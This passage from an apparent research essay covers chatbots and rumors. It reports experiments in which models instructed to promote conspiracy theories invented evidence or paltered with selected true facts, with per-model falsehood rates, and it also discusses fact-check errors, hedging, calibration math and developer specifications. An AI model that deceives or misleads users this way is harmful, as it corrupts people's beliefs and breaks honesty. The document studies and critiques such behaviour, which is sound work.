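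The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. The second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third experiment told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and the fourth tested four newer models, which were again allowed to lie.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | False share of claims when told to argue for it |
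|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

In the first two experiments, the models raised belief in the theory about as much as they lowered it. OpenAI's standard safeguards did almost nothing to prevent this, and standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. In the first experiment, however, large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. Arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favor.

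People did not seem to notice that the model was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than other participants rated the arguments against it, and they found the model less adversarial. That last rating is easy to understand, since everyone had picked a theory they half believed, and only the debunking model argued against it. The ratings also suggest that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is telling the truth.

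### Lies, true facts and later corrections

Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut the rise in belief by about two thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. In roughly 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by about 14 points in those conversations.

The other 85% of the conversations still raised belief somewhat. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context, which the researchers call paltering. In the quarter of the second experiment's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as the experiment's average. Checking each sentence of an answer therefore offers limited protection, just as it would with the true posts that Hu and colleagues combined to support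 false conclusions.

GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can do better than an added instruction. When told to promote the theory, the model argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. The other three newer models complied 88% to 97% of the time. Making more false claims did not obviously make the models more persuasive, since Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini and Grok did, though the share of its claims that were false was about half theirs.

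The researchers then told participants that the AI may have lied to them and had a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebut the false claims from their conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, one person's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 after the model argued for it, then dropped to 10 after the correction.

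This result is better than many experiments on human corrections would suggest, but the conditions were ideal. The correction came within minutes and began by discrediting the source. The correcting model also had the full transcript, so it could answer each claim. When a chatbot misleads someone at home, usually none of these conditions hold. A correction that arrives weeks later, from someone who doesn't know what the chatbot claimed, could be much less effective.

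In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share who would post in favor of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the share who would post in favor rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Belief in the theory, however, had risen by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale. A model can apparently make people believe something they still hesitate to say in public. Steele and colleagues described the same hesitation in people who hear a serious rumor they might have to take back.

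### When an AI fact-check is wrong

Discernment is the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Researchers measure it as average belief in true headlines minus average belief in false ones. DeVerna and colleagues found that AI fact-checks could reduce discernment, particularly when the AI gave a wrong or uncertain verdict.

A simple model shows how accuracy on false headlines can hide the problem. Suppose every verdict moves belief 10 points in its own direction, and let *a* be the share of true headlines the AI gets right and *b* the share of false ones. The change in discernment is then:

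change = 20 × (a + b − 1)

An AI that calls every headline false (a = 0, b = 1) lowers belief in true and false headlines alike, so discernment does not change. If the AI gets 90% of the false headlines and 40% of the true ones right, discernment rises by 6 points, but belief in the true headlines still falls by 2. This example leaves out "I'm not sure" answers, which can also mislead if readers take them as a sign that a false headline might be true.

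A newer study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), found that when AI fact-checkers labeled headlines correctly, they raised trust in true ones and lowered it in false ones, among both liberals and conservatives. This is compatible with DeVerna and colleagues' result, because people who follow correct verdicts will probably follow incorrect ones too. Better models should therefore do more good on average, but each remaining mistake may do as much harm as before.

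A conversational manner makes a chatbot's mistakes harder to catch. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a way to verify the answers made them more skeptical. In *Just the Facts*, a change of tone made little difference to how well accurate arguments worked. The two findings are compatible because Liao and Sundar measured trust in the chatbot, which matters most when the arguments are bad.

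### Asking Grok about a post

X users can ask Grok about a post by tagging the bot in a reply, and many ask whether the post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) summarizes two large studies of this practice. Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Bobek and colleagues examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok.

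Renault and colleagues also had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). With 188 posts, that gap is well within the range of chance.

The low agreement among the professionals suggests that many posts people ask about are vague, mixed or hard to settle, unlike the provably false claims in most audits. Two raters can also agree on a wrong verdict. Grok did worst in Full Fact's trial, but most of the errors in that trial involved pictures and videos.

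The people who asked Grok leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Each party may trust a different bot, or the two companies may just have different customers. Party seems to matter less once people talk to a model. Costello, Rabb and colleagues found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats in how much the conversations about the two shootings changed their beliefs. Political identity also did not predict susceptibility in the four experiments with models that could lie.

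Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies often reach only small audiences, so a reply may help the person who asked without slowing the rumor much. But the posts people ask about overlap little with those that receive Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate, so Grok's replies cover many posts that have no note.

### How chatbot corrections compare with human denials

The advice to give specific reasons still holds. Models had much less effect when they said a theory was false without arguing the point, and the same was true of a bare statement about election fraud. A single tailored message also worked, which suggests that a person could do as well by finding out why someone believes a rumor and answering that reason with good evidence. This is difficult because few people can recall the evidence on topics as varied as chemtrails, Roswell and the Kennedy assassination.

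The sizes of the effects are harder to compare, because a standard deviation depends on how much people's ratings vary, and the dialogue experiments selected people with similar ratings. *Just the Facts* puts the 2024 effects at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, well above the 0.39 that Chan and Albarracín gave for ordinary corrections of scientific claims in their 2025 reply to critics. But a fall of 12.1 points counted as 1.06 standard deviations when everyone had started between 25 and 75. After the Trump shooting, a fall of 7 points counted as 0.38 on people's own theories and 0.27 on a general question about a cover-up, where ratings varied more. The comparison with the list of facts is fairer, because both groups came from the same sample and used the same scale. Ratings fell about six points out of 100 more after the conversation than after the list.

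Perceived honesty may matter less for a chatbot than it did for the speakers in Bordia and colleagues' study of denials. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds did not substantially reduce its effect, and neither did calling it an expert. But these experiments did not compare a chatbot that people thought honest with one they thought dishonest. Also, in the four experiments with models that could lie, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the model argued for the theory or against it.

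People can also say they trust a source but not follow its corrections. In *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), participants trusted government fact-checks most but followed them least, while the opposite was true of AI fact-checks. Most of the headlines were political, so participants may have seen the government as checking claims about itself.

Berinsky advises correcting rumors through an unlikely source, such as a Republican senator who contradicts other Republicans. A chatbot has no obvious way to play that role. It has no office or party membership to risk, so when it contradicts one side, listeners don't get a comparable reason to believe it.

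### Survey volunteers and ordinary users

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take an online survey, and many dropped out or did not qualify. Boissin and colleagues recruited 8,274 people, of whom 1,997 finished and 955 met the criteria for analysis. The results describe believers who will explain their belief to a stranger and read the reply. The samples largely exclude believers who distrust chatbots or who close the window after the first objection. People who tag Grok on X differ from both groups, because many of them already doubt the post.

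Users' prior views may matter more when nobody has told the model to persuade. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. Their credibility ratings for the claims and ChatGPT's answers depended mainly on the users themselves, and those who accepted the scientific consensus gave higher ratings.

Ordinary chatbots have no standing instruction to debunk whatever the user believes, and FitzGerald and colleagues found that chatbots' resistance to conspiracy theories varied greatly by product and topic. Most of the experiments measured belief within minutes of the conversation. The two-month result rests mainly on one study of long-established theories, and the follow-ups on breaking news had mixed results.

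Costello, Pelrine and colleagues checked the conspiracy theories their participants had named and found that 91% were false and only 2% true, so a model instructed to argue against them was almost always right. Rumors differ mainly in that many turn out to be true, as in Zubiaga and colleagues' Twitter sample, so a model with the same instructions would often talk people out of true beliefs.

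## What should a model say while a rumor is unsettled?

A chatbot that treats every unconfirmed claim as false will eventually deny something that happened. Early on January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. When the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT about the capture a few hours later, the chatbot replied, "That didn't happen."

The opposite mistake is more familiar. Six of the 11 chatbots that NewsGuard tested in June 2025 confirmed a false rumor of secret Chinese flights to Iran. In both cases, the chatbots gave a verdict when they should have told the user who was making the claim. Fortune (2026) did this on the day of the raid, stating the attack as fact and attributing the news of Maduro's capture to the US government.

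### Denying a true event

*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (CJR, 2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, discusses WIRED's test. Perplexity also got the answer wrong. It said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The Tow Center warns that such answers could persuade users who have read accurate news that someone has manipulated them.

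The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so the absence of a January 2026 raid from its training data is no evidence either way about whether the raid happened. For older events, a missing record can be a good reason for doubt, which may be why models mistakenly doubt newer events on the same grounds.

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with old training data. The Tow Center disagreed, because ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly on January 5, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searches take time and computing power, so software decides which questions need one, and the companies don't disclose how. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing to it. If such filters react to questions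 that sound outlandish, they will fail most often on real news that is hard to believe.

A single retest is weak evidence about ChatGPT's software, because the same question can get different answers by chance. But the Tow Center is right that users can't tell whether a chatbot will search. A chatbot that hasn't searched could at least say that the event would be too recent for its training data.

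People also dismiss true rumors because they distrust the source. During a hostage siege at a Sydney café in December 2014, the radio host Ray Hadley said he had been in phone contact with one of the hostages. He had a reputation for spreading rumors, and that day he helped spread a false one about police raids. His claim about the hostage was true, but some Twitter users scoffed at it, and a police spokeswoman would not confirm it.

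Other claims that were dismissed early remain unsettled. *Rumors Have Rules* (American Scientist, 2024), adapted from an essay by Spiro and Starbird, calls the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory "potentially valid". A chatbot that had called the theory false would have had to withdraw that statement, even without proof that the theory was true.

### How often do models guess?

A model that recognized the limits of its knowledge could avoid many of these errors, but asking a model whether it knows something is a poor test of whether it does. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared what models knew about different periods with what they claimed to know about them. GPT-5's knowledge and its claims to knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know about the next seven quarters.

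The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions they don't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

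These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 30, the model with a guessing rate of 59% gets about 18 wrong and declines 12, while the model with a rate of 4% gets about one wrong and declines 29.

Whether guessing pays depends on how a grader scores it. If a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). Guessing beats declining when:

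p > c / (1 + c)

If a right answer earns one point and declining to answer earns zero, a model should always guess when there is no penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure, and if it loses four points, only when it is more than 80% sure. A developer who wants fewer guesses can therefore raise the penalty for wrong answers in training.

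The questions in Artificial Analysis's test have known answers, so a model with a low guessing rate there may still guess about whether a rumor is true. When a claim is unsettled, the best answer may be to describe the evidence so far rather than guess or refuse to answer.

### What hedges did on Twitter

People face the same choice when they pass on breaking news. In *Could This Be True?* (2016), Starbird, Spiro and colleagues examined tweets about six rumors, three from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and three from the Sydney siege. They classified each distinct tweet by whether it affirmed or denied the rumor and whether it expressed uncertainty, such as by hedging, asking a question or voicing doubt.

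| Rumor | Outcome | Tweets | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man had planned to propose to a woman hurt or killed in the Boston bombing | False | 3,146 | 2% |
| US agents staged the Boston bombing | False | 3,568 | 43% |
| A missing student was a suspect in the bombing | False | 27,934 | 12% |
| Hadley had spoken to a hostage | True | 2,679 | 23% |
| Police were raiding homes in a mostly Muslim part of Sydney | False | 1,338 | 11% |
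| The Sydney gunman was wearing a bomb | False | 2,583 | 23% |

How much uncertainty people expressed about a rumor didn't indicate whether it was true. They expressed it equally often about Hadley's true claim and the false one about a bomb, and hardly at all about the false story of the marriage proposal. Only one of the six rumors was true, so the table can't establish a general pattern, but it does show that a model can't judge a rumor by how cautiously people write about it.

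Starbird and colleagues distinguish hedges that point to a source ("police say", "reports state", "apparently") from hedges about whether the claim is plausible. The second kind includes personal hedges such as "I think", which mean that the speaker doesn't know, and impersonal ones such as "unconfirmed", which mean that the facts aren't known.

Chatbots need to distinguish what they don't know from what nobody has confirmed. A chatbot that hasn't searched can truthfully say that it doesn't know whether US forces have captured Maduro. It has no basis for calling the capture unconfirmed, because that is a claim about what other people have established. The cause of the fan blade failure on the Ryanair flight, however, is unconfirmed, because the investigators have not yet said what it was.

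A hedge can also cover the wrong claim. An Australian broadcaster tweeted that raids were taking place at homes in the Sydney suburb of Lakemba, and that it was unknown whether they were related to the siege. The tweet hedged only the link to the siege and stated the raids as fact, but there were no raids. Officers were touring a mosque as part of a police induction day. Of the 77 tweets that affirmed this rumor while expressing uncertainty, 70 were retweets of the broadcaster's.

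At first, 72% of the tweets about the student expressed uncertainty. That share suddenly dropped to 13% after someone falsely tweeted that the Boston police had named him over their radio. A model that searched just after that tweet would have found much more confident posts, although the evidence was no better. People stopped hedging because they thought the police had confirmed the rumor, which is a different process from the loss of hedges when models summarize one another.

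A police denial, not hedging, ended the rumor about Lakemba. The Australian Federal Police tweeted that the reports were incorrect, and people retweeted the denial 475 times. Afterward, only 39 tweets affirmed the rumor and 10 expressed uncertainty. A chatbot's hedging is appropriate before anyone can issue such a denial, but it is out of date once the denial has appeared.

### How readers react to "I'm not sure"

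*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on its opening words.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
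| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All of these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments for each phrase, so small differences mean little, but large ones are informative. "I'm not sure" made people disregard the answer almost completely, so a chatbot that opens with it out of habit will lead people to disregard its good answers as well as its bad ones. "I believe" sounds modest, but most people still relied on the answer.

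Expressing doubt about a rumor can increase belief in it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, the proportion of people who believed it rose by about 9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share it rose by about 10.

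ChatGPT was unsure about only two of the false headlines, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The model is also old. But its wording may explain why its doubt made people more likely to believe the headlines. When unsure, it often said first that the event was possible and then that it had no information. For someone who would otherwise have rejected the headline, "it is possible" may have been the most memorable part. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people judged the model's own answer, whereas here they judged a claim they had already read.

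False certainty also did harm in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. Of the 20 true headlines, ChatGPT confirmed only three, was unsure about 13 and called four false. Belief in those four fell by about 13 points. Fact-checks written by people improved discernment by 18 points, mainly because they raised belief in true headlines. An answer about a rumor should therefore confirm any parts that are true as well as cast doubt on the rest.

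Readers may also act on a claim they don't trust. In a 1997 study of simulated stock trading, DiFonzo and Bordia found that people traded on rumors they called unreliable. An "unverified" label can therefore change what people say about a rumor more than what they do about it. If the user is about to sell shares or leave home, the chatbot should discuss that decision directly.

Links don't guarantee that readers will judge an answer more accurately. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust in an answer they only weakly support. Five links to copies of one report could make a properly hedged answer look more certain than it is.

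### Does "not sure" help a false rumor?

Berinsky would object to much of this hedging. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, he defines success as outright rejection of a rumor, and argues that even a "not sure" answer "enhances the credibility of rumors". News reports about polls often treat people who are unsure about a rumor as almost as worrying as those who believe it. By Berinsky's argument, a chatbot that tells millions of people that a false claim is unconfirmed makes the claim more credible.

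His argument is strong for the death panels rumor, because anyone could read the law and see that it contained none. He deliberately chose a rumor that uncontested facts could disprove. But his argument doesn't show that people should reject a claim before such facts exist. On the first day, nobody can be sure which rumors will turn out to be like death panels and which will turn out to be like Hadley's phone call.

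*Rumors Have Rules* makes the opposing case. Officials sometimes have reasons to hide information, so a rumor may be the first sign of a real problem, such as pollution that a company has concealed. An authority that wrongly calls such a claim false also loses trust, as Spiro and Starbird warned about the laboratory theory. Admitting uncertainty could help rebuild that trust, though American Scientist presents this as a hope rather than an experimental result.

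The two positions are easier to compare with numbers. A speaker is well calibrated if about 30 of every 100 claims that they rate as 30% likely turn out to be true. One way to score a rating is the squared error, or the square of the gap between the rating and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If a claim has probability *p* of being true and a chatbot rates it at *q*:

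expected squared error = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The table applies this to a claim with a 30% chance of being true.

| Answer | Rating *q* | Error if true | Error if false | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is true" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| "That is false" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| "The odds are even" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "There's about a 30% chance" | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

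The flat denial would be right seven times out of ten, but it does worse on average than admitting doubt because each of its three mistakes has the largest possible error. The 30% rating has the lowest average error, 0.21, which no wording can remove because it comes from the uncertainty of the claim itself.

The same formula partly supports Berinsky. For a claim with a 10% chance of being true, a flat denial has an expected error of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for "the odds are even" and 0.09 for "10%". Denial has a lower expected error than even odds whenever the probability is below 25%. A chatbot that answers "nobody knows" to everything will therefore often treat far-fetched rumors as toss-ups when it would be more accurate to call them false.

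The calculation assumes that the chatbot can estimate the probability, which is the hard part. It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If a dam has a 5% chance of bursting, the honest estimate is 5%, but anyone living below it should still leave.

### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also advises models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm.

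The ranking fits questions that have a known answer. For an unsettled rumor, "investigators have not yet found the cause" can itself be a confident, correct answer. The ranking also doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which determines when a model should guess, as the scoring example showed.

By default, OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty in ordinary language rather than percentages, so a 30% estimate might become "probably not, but it could be true". Readers can understand such wording at least roughly. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people gave numerical values to 14 phrases such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", and they generally gave higher numbers to more confident phrases. However, participants could not check the statements they were shown, and people may read "unlikely" differently when they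 already have a view of the rumor.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should base that confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when they conflict with an official body's position. This would have mattered after Hurricane Katrina, when the mayor and the police chief endorsed rumors that turned out to be unsubstantiated. Anthropic also condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people, so Claude should say when the evidence leans one way.

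These documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI says the Model Spec is partly a target rather than a claim about how its models already behave. The company keeps adjusting that target. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In March, OpenAI had changed one of its models to give fewer unnecessary caveats. The two aims are compatible only if training removes reflexive caveats and keeps informative ones.

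### An answer to an open claim

Three weeks after the raid on Caracas, President Trump told the New York Post that US forces had used a secret weapon he called "the discombobulator". He said the Venezuelans had Russian and Chinese rockets but nothing worked when they pressed the buttons, Fortune (2026) reported on January 24. Suppose a user asked a chatbot that day whether the weapon was real. The invented answer below assumes the chatbot searched and found no independent evidence.

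> President Trump says that US forces used a secret weapon to stop Venezuela from firing its rockets during the raid on January 3. As of January 24, I can't find any evidence for this that doesn't come from him. The raid is well established, and US forces did capture Nicolás Maduro, but neither fact shows how they got past Venezuela's defenses. Trump also said after the raid that "a certain expertise" had turned off most of the lights in Caracas, but he is the source for that too. The White House did not immediately respond when asked for more information about the weapon. A technical description from the Pentagon or an independent inspection of the Venezuelan equipment would help settle this, though the details may stay secret for a long time. It's worth checking again in a week, or sooner if the Pentagon comments.

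The answer never uses the word "possible", and it presents the weapon, rather than the raid, as uncertain. The table shows which parts rest on evidence and which rest mainly on judgment.

| Part of the answer | Basis | Evidence or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| What is claimed, and by whom | Repeated statements from one source add little evidence | Sound reasoning, but no direct test of how readers respond |
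| What is confirmed | Human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines | Indirect evidence |
| No opening "I'm not sure" | People almost never relied on answers that began this way | Evidence from a small number of judgments per phrase |
| What would settle it | Models did this in the conversations after the Trump shooting, which lowered belief | Indirect evidence, since nobody tested this part separately |
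| When to check again | Many rumors are settled within hours or days, but military secrets may not be | Judgment |

If a user asks, "But do you think it's true?", repeating that the rumor is unconfirmed would be evasive. The chatbot could answer that US forces probably used some technical means against the defenses, but that it's a much stronger claim to say a single weapon stopped every rocket. The stronger claim can't be more likely than the weaker one, because it can be true only if the weaker one is. The chatbot should present any estimate of how likely either claim is as a judgment.

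The date in the answer matters because another model could retrieve the text months later, after the Pentagon has described the weapon or an inspection has ruled it out. Without the date, "I can't find any evidence" would look like a current finding.
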